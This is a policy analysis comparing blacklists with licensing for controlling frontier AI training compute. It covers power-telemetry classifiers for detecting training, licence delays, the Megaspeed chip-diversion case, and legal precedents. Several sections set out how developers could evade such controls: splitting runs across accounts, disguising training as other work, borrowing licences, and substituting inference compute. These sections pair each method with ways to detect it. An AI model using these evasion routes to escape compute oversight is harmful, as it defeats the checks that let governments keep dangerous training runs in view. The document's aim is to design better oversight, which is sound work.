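About 44% of firms told the FCA that they resolve a name alert within one working day on average, but more than a quarter take three to five days. Poor records can make alerts harder to resolve. Some firms had customers whose date of birth was missing or a placeholder. If Mr Kuznetsov's bank had kept such a record, the reviewer could not have cleared him by comparing birth dates.

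Better software could prevent many false alerts. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve Board study, compared large language models with the approximate name matching that banks commonly use. The study paired each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists with an identical copy, a different way of writing it, a similar name or address belonging to someone else, and an unrelated one. For example, "Mellat Insurance Company" should match "Mellat Ins. Co." but not "Mellot Insurance Corp."

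Across these 2,756 pairs, the language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best approximate method and detected 11% more of the true matches. However, half the pairs were true matches, compared with five in a million for the invented provider. A 92% reduction would leave that provider with 400 false alerts, so even if the software caught all five listed customers, only about 1.2% of its alerts would be correct.

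The models were also more than 10,000 times slower, at almost half a second per pair. Making the provider's first 20 billion comparisons with them one at a time would take about 285 years, while rechecking the 5,000 alerts would take less than 40 minutes. Allen and Hatfield suggest a similar division of work, with the fast method used for the clear cases and a language model only for the doubtful ones.

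Their study left out the names of individuals, which are harder to match. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested such names on 12,200 invented customers, using the UK and EU lists. Depending on the model, 0.6 to 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 were sent to a second reviewer, compared with 24.4 under a simple rule based on dates of birth. The language models reviewed only customers who had already raised an alert. The approximate matching that raised the alerts found 69% of listed people with Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling, and later review could not recover the rest.

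### Customers that banks avoid altogether

False-alert rates don't count customers a bank turns away before any review. Failing to comply with sanctions can bring fines in the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a study of name matching. An account for a small charity or a money-transfer company may earn the bank very little by comparison, so the bank can decide that such customers as a group aren't worth the risk.

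In 2013, Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies because it was worried about money laundering and terrorist financing. One was Dahabshiil, which was not on a sanctions list and which many Somali families relied on for money from relatives abroad.

Banks also add names of their own. The FCA found that firms and their software suppliers keep private lists of parties they suspect, and considers this good practice. A private list may catch a shell company that the official list missed, but an innocent customer on it has no government decision to appeal.

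Something similar may already be happening with AI chips. If Nvidia's reported halt on AI servers for Southeast Asia also covered American companies there, which the November rule exempts, it went further than the law required.

Compute providers would have less reason to turn away large customers than small ones. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a customer with 150 H100s pays about $2.6 million a year, which easily justifies a few hours of review. A foreign student who rents one chip for a weekend pays about $100, and a provider may prefer to lose the sale rather than do the review. Blacklist screening could therefore lead providers to exclude many small foreign customers, whereas a licence requirement for frontier training would not affect them.

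### Telling training from other work

False alerts under licensing would come mainly from lawful work that looks like training. A provider has to distinguish training from scientific computing and from inference (running a finished model to answer users' questions), and all three can occupy thousands of chips.

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model processes some data, and a backward pass, in which the software calculates how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and inference doesn't have one. After both passes, the chips exchange their results before the next step. They use less power during the exchange, so the power use of a large run rises and falls regularly, about once a second.

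According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), the electrical load from training is fairly constant over longer periods, while the load from inference follows users' daily and weekly habits.

A provider can look for these patterns in readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. These readings don't reveal a customer's code or data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of them once a second during 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip. When nobody tried to disguise the work, their software classified 98.2% of the recordings correctly. It correctly identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training.

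An inspector who doesn't trust those readings could measure the electricity directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They used five-second recordings to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including for models their software had not seen before.

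A meter for a whole building is cheaper than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a whole-building meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The method looks for the once-a-second rhythm in power draw and tracks it as its speed changes.

These error rates are still too high for a provider to act on a single reading. Rahman and Tajdari used 30-second recordings, and there are 2,880 such intervals in a day. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a chip doing only lawful work would be mistaken for training about 88 times a day. They point out that a provider can require stronger evidence before flagging a job, which wrongly flags fewer lawful customers but misses more training.

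Combining many readings also reduces false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues combined a whole day's recordings and got 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of lawful work. At that rate, the hypothetical provider would expect to flag 0.24 lawful customers instead of 8, and nearly nine in ten of its alerts would be correct.

Real customers will probably be harder to classify. Combining readings removes random errors, but a lawful job with the same rhythm as training will show it in every reading. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of large batches of inference, such as running thousands of test questions through a model overnight. A climate simulation can also resemble training because it can alternate between calculating and exchanging results. The hardware can add a rhythm too. On the single chip that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the power-management system produced a slow rhythm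 whenever the load varied.

The tests also differ from a provider's ordinary workload. Training made up 62% of the jobs that Rahman and Tajdari recorded, and none used more than eight chips. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real AI data centre to check their simulation against.

### Lawful training and new kinds of work

Even a classifier that detected training perfectly would flag some lawful customers, because the rule forbids only large unlicensed runs. Suppose a company rents 5,000 chips and trains 100 small models on them. The provider correctly detects training, and the company's total compute exceeds the threshold, but no single run does. The provider would have to check which chips exchange data with each other to see that the jobs are separate.

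The line between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the best ones, so a single job involves a lot of both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become too similar for regulation to rely on the distinction.

An authority could instead approve the patterns of common lawful jobs and investigate everything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which inspectors read the code of any job that doesn't match an approved pattern. Whenever a new type of work appeared, the software would need an update and inspectors would need access to the code. This is a default-deny rule for computing jobs, and researchers trying something new would be the most likely to face inspection.

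Exemptions can require even finer distinctions. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which developers also train and run on AI chips. An operator can't use a classifier that separates training from inference to determine whether a model is a recommender system, so the operator would need to see documents or inspect the software.

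### The price of stopping the wrong job

If a provider wrongly stops a job on 50,000 chips for one day, at $2 per chip-hour, the idle chips cost

50,000 × 24 × $2 = $2.4 million

This covers only the rent. If the chips were being used to answer questions for a hospital or a bank, customers would also lose that service.

If the eight lawful customers in the licensing example each have 50,000 chips and lose a day, together they lose $19.2 million. The 5,000 false alerts under the blacklist would have to cost customers an average of $3,840 each to match that. Most cloud customers probably don't lose that much from a day's delay, so the eight mistakes under licensing could cost more in total than the 5,000 false alerts.

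The provider can avoid most of this by letting the job continue while it questions the customer. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so an unlicensed run would need more than five days to reach 10^25 FLOP. A provider that noticed the run on its first day would have time to talk to the customer before stopping it. A bank can't do the same with a suspicious payment, because the money may be gone within seconds.

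### Waiting for a licence

A developer can also lose money before its run begins if the authority takes longer than expected to grant the licence. The closest American evidence comes from export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security took an average of 38 days to decide an application in fiscal 2023, when it processed nearly 38,000 and approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, when the bureau processed about 30,500 applications, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

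Most of the increase in the average between 2023 and 2025 had happened by 2024, under the previous administration. Critics usually compare 2025 with 2023, though, and in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren links the delays to the Commerce Department's loss of about a fifth of its staff.

The official average doesn't fully reflect what went wrong in 2025, because it leaves out applications until officials decide them. A growing pile of old cases can therefore leave the figure almost unchanged. The law firm Buchanan's notice *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications* reports that licensing officers confirmed the bureau had received an instruction to "hold without action" all new applications filed after 5 February. Later that year, officials told Reuters the backlog was the worst in more than 30 years, according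 to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export license backlog in 30 years*.

Two surveys suggest that some exporters waited much longer. In early 2026, 31 technology exporters answered a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to the resulting paper, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days, and 54% said they had lost business because of delays. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) describes a US-China Business Council survey, also covering 31 companies, in which 31% had applications pending for one to two years.

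Both samples are small, and companies with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The respondents also sell mostly advanced technology, much of it to China. Officials have good reason to examine those sales closely. Chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry figures in Transport Topics.

A training authority with only 40 applications a year could still develop such a backlog. Several exporters told CSIS that officials had apparently finished reviewing their applications and were waiting for policy guidance from the bureau's leaders, which can delay 40 applications as easily as 30,000. The law already requires the bureau to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but this evidently did not prevent the long waits.

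Suppose a developer applies for a licence and rents 50,000 chips from day 62, when it expects an answer. If the answer comes on day 180, the chips will have sat idle for 118 days at a cost of $283 million, which is more than the $216 million rent for a 90-day training run on the same chips. A slow but predictable authority would do much less harm, because the developer could apply earlier or book the chips for later.

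The 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 slowed the bureau's review of licences, so exporters had to wait. If an authority that licensed training closed for as long, a developer with 50,000 idle chips could lose $103 million. When an agency that keeps a blacklist stops adding names, lawful customers face no delay, but exporters can keep supplying companies that it might otherwise have listed. Warren complains in her letter that the bureau had added no names to the Entity List between October 2025 and late July 2026.

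### Lawful applicants who are refused

An authority may also refuse a developer who meets its conditions. Such mistakes are hard to count, because nobody finds out whether the refused run would have been safe. The 85% approval rate for export licences doesn't help much with the count, since some of the other 15% may have deserved refusal. Companies in Zheng's survey complained of being unjustifiably refused permission to share controlled technology with foreign employees, but the survey includes only their side.

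The standard for approval can also change with the government. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences to supply companies on the Entity List, or over 500 a year. From April to December 2025, the bureau granted 16. It describes the earlier practice as "rubber-stamping". Officials either approved many sales they should have refused or later refused many they should have approved, and you can't tell from the totals which. A developer planning a run two years ahead would have to guess who will judge its application.

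### Figures that would settle the dispute

Providers could measure how often they would stop the wrong job, without actually stopping any jobs. They could run a classifier for six months on customers whose work they can confirm, and publish how many it flagged, with separate figures for inference, scientific computing and small training runs. The rate should be per customer over the whole period, because an error rate for 30-second recordings is a poor guide to how many customers would get a call.

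The most useful figures on licensing are the time within which officials decide 90% of applications, and the number and age of those still pending. BIS could publish both for AI chips now. An authority that licenses AI training could also publish how often it reverses a refusal.

Decision times probably matter more than classification errors. In the examples above, one licence that arrives 118 days late costs almost 15 times as much as wrongly stopping eight large customers for a day. If an authority decided nine in ten applications within 30 days and the rest soon after, developers could plan around the wait, and the objection about idle chips would be much weaker. If one in ten took more than six months, about four of the invented provider's 40 runs would be late each year, however well the provider could recognise training.

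## Who has reason to evade, and how evasion is detected

A developer that has waited six months for a licence may be tempted to train without one. Licensing may therefore give even developers with nothing to hide a reason to evade the rule, whereas under a blacklist only listed parties have one.

### When evasion pays

A party that cares only about money will evade a rule when

cost of evasion + probability of detection × penalty < value of the run

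The value of a forbidden run is how much more it is worth to the party than its best lawful alternative. If that value is $500 million, hiding the run costs $50 million and the penalty is $1 billion, evasion pays when the chance of detection is below 45%.

This assumes that a developer caught breaking the rule can still use the model. If the provider stops the run before it finishes, the developer also loses the $500 million, and evasion is profitable only if the chance of detection is below 30%. Early detection also matters because some parties abroad are beyond the reach of any court and will never pay a penalty. For them, evasion is profitable unless the provider stops at least 90% of such runs before they finish.

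A developer that expects to get its licence eventually gains only time by training without one. In the earlier example, 118 days of idle chips cost $283 million. Assuming the same penalty and hiding costs, and no early stop, evasion would pay at any detection rate below 23%. If the authority answered within 30 days, the wait would cost $72 million and evasion would pay only below about 2%, so faster decisions would reduce the number of evaders.

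Some ways of avoiding a licence are lawful. A developer that trains a smaller model to stay below the threshold complies with the rule, and one that moves its training abroad may break no law. Borrowing another developer's licence is more clearly evasion. If the licence covers a fixed amount of compute, the lender has to give up some of its own allowance and risks losing the licence. A licence that allows any number of runs is easier to lend, which is a drawback of the charter-style licence described earlier.

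### A new name for a few emails

Few parties have a reason to evade a blacklist, but those that do can try a cheap method: they can set up a company that isn't on the list. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested how easily someone could do this anonymously. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 firms in 182 countries that form companies for clients. (A later paper from the project puts the number of enquiries at 7,146.)

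The consultants wanted shell companies, which have a legal identity but little or no business of their own and can cost as little as a few hundred dollars. International standards require countries to make sure the authorities can find a shell company's real owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firm that forms the company asks for identification.

Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any. Most enquiries got no reply, so only 8.4% of all enquiries in the international sample and 9.2% in the American one led to an offer without identification. A customer would have had to write to about a dozen firms to get such an offer.

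Findley and his co-authors assigned different customers to the firms at random, to see whether the firms were more careful with suspicious ones. In the international sample, 8.7% of enquiries from consultants in low-risk countries such as Denmark led to an offer without identification. For consultants who worked in government procurement in countries known for corruption, the figure was 8.9%. For customers whose profile suggested terrorist financing, it was 5.4%, so they would have needed only about 18 emails on average to get such an offer.

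*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round from 2020 and 2021. Many countries had tightened their rules on company ownership by then, yet 10% of enquiries led to an offer without identification, compared with 8.7% in the first round. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the increase may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement.

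The experiment measured only offers of companies, and a listed party that acquired one would still have to obtain 32,000 linked chips. A compute provider would want to know how a month-old firm with no employees planned to pay $350 million. Shell companies are therefore more useful for small orders. For a frontier training run, a listed party would probably need a partner with a plausible business of its own.

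The first round also found that firms forming companies almost always asked for identification in several countries that regulate them. A government could regulate compute providers in the same way under either blacklist screening or default-deny licensing.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with a plausible business, reportedly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. American prosecutors now allege that some of the chips bought on its behalf went to China.

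According to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents visited its premises. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, its parent company and its subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, according to AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026).

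The diversion remains an allegation. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges on 8 December against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, and two men first charged in March. According to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026), prosecutors say Shao financed purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed, helped ship them to China and used his own companies as a front. They also say some of the chips went to a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. One defendant is awaiting trial, and the department describes Shao and the other as fugitives.

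Megaspeed has denied breaking the rules. In a December 2025 statement, quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. In November 2026 it said it was investigating whether it had complied with export controls.

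The blacklist was slow, whatever a court decides. A supplier that checked Megaspeed's name against it before 23 November 2026 would have found nothing, although the government had been investigating for about two years. Nvidia stopped selling to the company 17 months before the government listed it. A licence requirement would have made Megaspeed apply before receiving any chips, but officials might well have approved the application. Nvidia's top lawyer said that its own customer review of Megaspeed raised no "red flags", according to CNA's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

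Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that suspicion grew partly because Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data-centre capacity seemed to explain. An inspector can look for such a gap without knowing who the final customer is, but the gap only shows that some chips are unaccounted for. They could be in a warehouse, or in a data centre the company hasn't declared yet.

Other diversions are better documented but much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each.

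At that price, the 50 shipments contained roughly 440 chips. If they were all H100s running at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is below the EU threshold. A smuggler would need about 70 times as many chips to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. C4ADS counted only the shipments it found, so the real total is probably higher.

### When Britain reversed the default

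Britain faced an extreme version of the renaming problem with drugs. Its main drug law, the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, bans substances by listing them. By the early 2010s, chemists were slightly altering listed drugs and selling the results openly as "legal highs". European monitors counted 101 new substances in 2014, about two a week, and Parliament could not update the list fast enough.

The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 reversed the default, so altering a banned drug's molecule no longer makes it legal to sell. Since May 2016 it has been an offence to produce, supply or import for human consumption any substance capable of a psychoactive effect, unless the law exempts it. The exemptions include alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines.

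The Home Office reviewed the results in 2018. More than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs, and open sales had largely ended. The share of people aged 16 to 24 who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 2.6% in 2015/16 to 1.2% in 2016/17. Among all adults under 60, it fell from 0.7% to 0.4%. Limited evidence suggested that prices had risen. But street dealers had taken over much of the trade, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners.

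The review compared Britain before and after the Act, so it can't show how much of the change the Act caused. Ministers also banned more synthetic cannabinoids under the older law in December 2016, which may account for some of the decline.

Large cloud companies have known addresses and a lot to lose, so most would probably stop serving unlicensed training runs, just as shops stopped selling legal highs. Street dealing is harder to reproduce with AI compute, because a dealer can carry the stock in a pocket, whereas 32,000 H100s with their servers and cooling draw around 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

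To be worthwhile, a licensing authority would have to catch a much larger share of offenders than a drug law needs to. If half as many people take a dangerous drug, it will probably do about half as much damage. But if the authority stops half of the dangerous training runs, one of the others may still produce a model that spreads everywhere.

### Runs split into smaller parts

A developer without a licence might divide a large run into parts that each stay below the threshold. This is called structuring, a term borrowed from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and federal law makes it a crime to split up a deposit to avoid the report, even if the money was obtained legally. Legislators could ban splitting training runs in the same way, but providers would still have to find the parts.

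*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers three forms of evasion: running parts of a training run one after another, running them at the same time under different accounts, and disguising training as other work. It proposes a two-stage check.

1. The provider looks at each job's total operations, operations per second and speed of connection between machines. If any of these is above a set limit, the job counts as possible training. The limit on operations has to be well below the legal threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP when the threshold is 10^26, because a split run consists of smaller jobs.
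2. The provider adds up a customer's possible training jobs, including those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If their combined operations or speed exceed the legal limits, an inspector takes a closer look.

The November export rule counts linked data centres together for a similar reason. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a training run would not defeat their check, because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs.

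They aim to slow evasion until a training run takes three years or more, by which time other developers will have moved far ahead. They don't expect to make evasion impossible. This approach, like raising the threshold every year, works only if a model's danger depends on how far ahead of other models it is.

The case that detection is feasible assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training runs, that these providers can record the necessary data, know who their customers are, and share reports on large jobs, and that developers are in a hurry. *Global Shell Games* makes the assumption that providers know their customers look the weakest. If a developer splits a run across accounts, parts that run at the same time may reveal their connection through the data they exchange, but the provider can link parts that run one after another only if it knows that the accounts have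 the same owner.

Seferis and Fist reason through these scenarios without testing the method on real or simulated jobs, so they report no detection rate. They also say the method would fail if developers could train the parts of a model separately, with almost no communication between them. The experiments they cite date from 2023 and 2024 and used hardware about a thousandth of frontier scale, which makes them weak evidence about what developers can do at the end of 2026.

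The check would also flag many lawful customers, such as the company described earlier that trains 100 small models on 5,000 chips. Seferis and Fist accept this because they prefer some unnecessary inspections to missing a dangerous run. That trade-off is reasonable if jobs continue during the inspection. The hypothetical provider has only 160 large customers that aren't carrying out runs above the threshold, so it could question them all.

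### More computation after training

A developer may not need to hide a large training run if a smaller model can make up the difference with extra inference compute, as OpenAI's o1-mini did.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how far inference compute can replace training compute. A developer can usually train with about a hundredth of the compute by using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than the most economical amount. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to 1 million times more inference compute can reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. These estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

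A developer that trains a model with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 saves about $346 million at 2023 prices. If an answer from the larger model would cost one cent, an answer from the smaller one costs between $1 and $10, so the developer uses up the savings after between 35 million and 350 million answers. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but a group that wanted a few thousand answers to very hard questions would keep almost all of the savings.

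The loophole is therefore widest for small numbers of difficult tasks, which could include planning a cyberattack or designing a weapon. Most developers who use more inference compute do so to improve their products, but a licensing authority would miss a capable model whether or not its developer intended to evade the rules.

Developers can also save training compute by using an existing model to help train a new one, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate can reduce the compute needed by up to ten times. They recommend that regulators consider both these savings and inference compute when applying thresholds. Inference compute would be difficult to consider before training starts, because neither the provider nor the authority can know how much computation a user will later spend on each answer.

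A law could instead define dangerous models by what they can do, much as the British Act defines drugs by their effect. This definition would cover a small model that becomes dangerous when given a lot of time to work on each answer. But as with the definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a provider could not use it before training.

A plain blacklist of persons and the November rule's limit on computing capacity avoid this loophole because they cover inference as well as training. But neither would stop an unlisted developer from training a small, dangerous model.

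### Measuring evasion

Researchers could test compute providers much as Findley and his co-authors tested company agents. With the consent of a provider's managers, but without telling its monitoring staff, the researchers could run split and undeclared training jobs at a safe scale. The provider would then publish the share of these jobs its staff caught, how long they took to catch them, and how many lawful customers they flagged over the same period.

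If the staff caught 45 of 50 such runs in time, the true detection rate would probably lie between 78% and 97%. That is well above the 30% needed to deter a developer that could be made to pay $1 billion in the example at the start of this section. It might still fall short of the 90% needed in that example to deter someone beyond the reach of the courts.

A high detection rate helps only with monitored chips, so the authority would also need to know about the rest. At 40% utilisation, about 2,600 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three years, the delay that Seferis and Fist consider safe. Governments could estimate how many chips are outside the regime by comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips inspectors find in data centres.

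An American licence requirement might not stop an American developer that could rent enough chips abroad without a licence. The developer would gain little by moving if foreign providers could offer only a few thousand chips, but if they could offer tens of thousands, a developer refused a licence in the United States might move its training run to a country where nobody would inspect it.

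## What the list-keeper or licensing authority must do

Under either rule, the compute provider mostly looks up decisions that a public authority has made. A list-keeper has to find dangerous parties and be able to justify naming them, whereas a licensing authority can wait for applications from developers, who have to prove that they meet its conditions.

### Looking for suspects and waiting for applicants

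The US Entity List shows how much searching a list-keeper does. A committee of officials from several departments can add a party if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that it threatens American security or foreign policy. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, officials made 1,840 checks on the users of American exports in 73 countries that year, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped.

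A licensing authority also has to look for developers that train without applying, but the others identify themselves by applying. If a list-keeper can't decide about a developer, the developer keeps training, whereas under licensing it has to wait for a decision.

### When the authority stops working

A blacklist doesn't stop new threats until the list-keeper adds them. BIS added 463 entries to the Entity List in 2022 and 465 in 2023, according to a letter from Senator Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee. She criticized a gap of almost ten months in additions, during which BIS would have added about 370 more at the 2023 rate.

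Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. China's foreign ministry, quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), accused the United States of politicising trade and technology. Warren and Beijing both complain that diplomacy decides who is on the list, though they disagree about nearly everything else here.

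BIS still enforced the restrictions on parties already listed. In February 2026, it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for exporting chip-making equipment to a listed party. A list that isn't being updated mainly benefits parties not yet named, and it harms listed parties who deserve to come off.

United Nations sanctions committees had a similar problem in the first half of 2026. They did only minimal work because members could not agree on who should chair them, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida committee still added a name to its list in March, as the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) records.

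When a licensing authority stops processing applications, lawful work that depends on its approval stops too. The US government shutdown of late 2025 allows a direct comparison between blacklisting and licensing, because the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, both keeps a blacklist and grants licences for exceptions to it. Thompson Hine's *Status of Trade-Related Agency Operations During Government Shutdown* (2025) explains that OFAC would keep administering its list and could impose new sanctions, but would hold most licence applications until Congress restored funding.

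BIS would generally stop processing applications and accepting new ones, according to International Trade Insights (2025). It made an exception for emergencies. Exporters could email a request for priority if a shipment was urgently needed for national security or to protect life and property (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety*). An ordinary commercial AI training run would probably not have qualified as an emergency.

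The difference was partly due to funding. The Patent and Trademark Office expected to stay open during a shutdown because fees fund it (Department of Commerce, 2025). An AI licensing authority could also fund itself with fees. If an hour of expert time costs $150, the 1,200-hour assessment assumed earlier would cost $180,000, or about 0.05% of the cost of a $350 million training run.

Legislators could also protect runs that have already begun. American law keeps many federal licences valid while the agency considers a timely renewal request. Under a similar rule, a closed licensing office would delay new runs but would not interrupt a 90-day run on day 40.

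### Kadi and the right to answer

The best-known legal test of a blacklist began in October 2001, when a UN sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, at the request of the United States. The committee named him as "being associated with" Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda, according to Clingendael's *Reversing the Burden of Proof in EU Terrorist Listing Cases*. The European Union then froze his funds.

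In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the freeze as it applied to Kadi, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a chance to answer it. The European Commission then got a summary of reasons from the UN committee, passed it to Kadi and, with no other evidence, kept him on the EU list.

Kadi sued again, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the authority must give the listed person at least the summary of reasons, let him reply, and examine his reply carefully and impartially. The authority must do this before it decides to keep someone on the list. It can make a first listing without warning, since a person who knew about it could move his money.

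If the listed person goes to court, the authority must show that its reasons are well founded, and the person does not have to prove them unfounded. One reason is enough to justify the listing if it is sufficiently serious and the evidence supports it. The authority may withhold some evidence from the person for security reasons, but not from the judges, who must consider how much weight to give evidence the person could not answer.

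The Commission lost. As the journal article *Commission v. Kadi* explains, most of the reasons were detailed enough for Kadi to answer, but no evidence supported the allegations he disputed. The UN committee had already removed him from its own list in October 2012, 11 years after adding him.

An Advocate General, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, had recommended that judges review the procedure normally but the substance only to a limited extent. Under the stricter standard, if the evidence that a laboratory is planning something dangerous comes from a spy, a government may prefer to lose the case, or never list the laboratory, rather than reveal its source to a judge.

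A person on the UN's list for Islamic State and al-Qaeda can also ask an independent Ombudsperson to review the case. By 2024, the sanctions committee had granted 71 such requests and denied 31, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024). The 70% success rate is not the list's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask, and some may have been dangerous when the committee listed them. But it is high enough to suggest that a compute blacklist would need a similar procedure from the start, since a developer cannot wait 11 years for a remedy.

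### What an applicant needs

Under licensing, the developer has to prove that it qualifies, so it needs to know in advance what counts as proof. A condition such as "adequate security" would leave too much to the judgment of the official who reads the application. A published condition could instead specify which attacks the developer's defences must withstand and which outside team tests those defences.

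Deadlines matter as much. According to CSIS's survey of exporters, BIS is supposed to take nine days for a first look, give other agencies 30 days to share their views, and send any disagreement through two committees, all within the 90-day legal limit. Only 22% of respondents said their average wait was within that limit. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) found that 30% of companies thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, and 47% thought the same of the other agencies involved.

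A bill introduced in April would require BIS to decide within 90 days, and to tell the applicant why if it had not decided after 120 days (congress.wiki, *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, 2026). Reasons help the applicant correct a weak application and give an appeal body something to examine. At present, a refused exporter can appeal to a senior official in the same department, but Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual court review. A listed person in Europe has a much stronger right to challenge the evidence than a refused exporter in America.

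A deadline also needs a consequence. Existing laws offer at least three.

| If the authority misses its deadline | Where this happens | Danger for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant may go ahead | Many business permits under the EU's Services Directive | A dangerous run starts without review |
| The application stays pending | US export licences, in practice | A harmless run waits indefinitely |
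| The applicant may ask another body to decide | Planning applications in England, usually after eight weeks | The other body may know less about AI |

The English rule looks most suitable for very large runs, because a case is not decided by default when officials are slow or short of staff. But the appeal body would need its own experts and deadline, or the delay would only move there.

### What chemicals law taught regulators

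The burden of proof also affects how much a regulator learns. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could require tests of one of them, it had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to a lot of it, and it often needed test data to show this.

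In the following decades the EPA required companies to test only about 200 of these chemicals. In 1989, after ten years of work, it tried to ban most uses of asbestos, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. Producers of new chemicals had to give 90 days' notice but did not have to run safety tests first, and only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests and required it to reach a decision on each new chemical.

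The European Union took the opposite approach in its chemicals regulation, REACH, which came into force in 2007. Under its "no data, no market" rule, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit safety data, including for most substances that had been on sale for decades. By the last main deadline in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances.

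A 2018 German review found that about a third of the REACH files it examined for high-volume chemicals lacked required information. Companies will submit files if their sales depend on it, but someone still has to check that the files are adequate.

Supporters of licensing can fairly claim that REACH got far more information out of companies than the American law did. But registration under REACH isn't really a licence. A company can start production if the European Chemicals Agency does not object within three weeks, and the agency examines most files in depth later or not at all. The EU requires actual permission only for certain very hazardous substances. So a government could learn a good deal by requiring safety data before every large training run, without having to approve each run.

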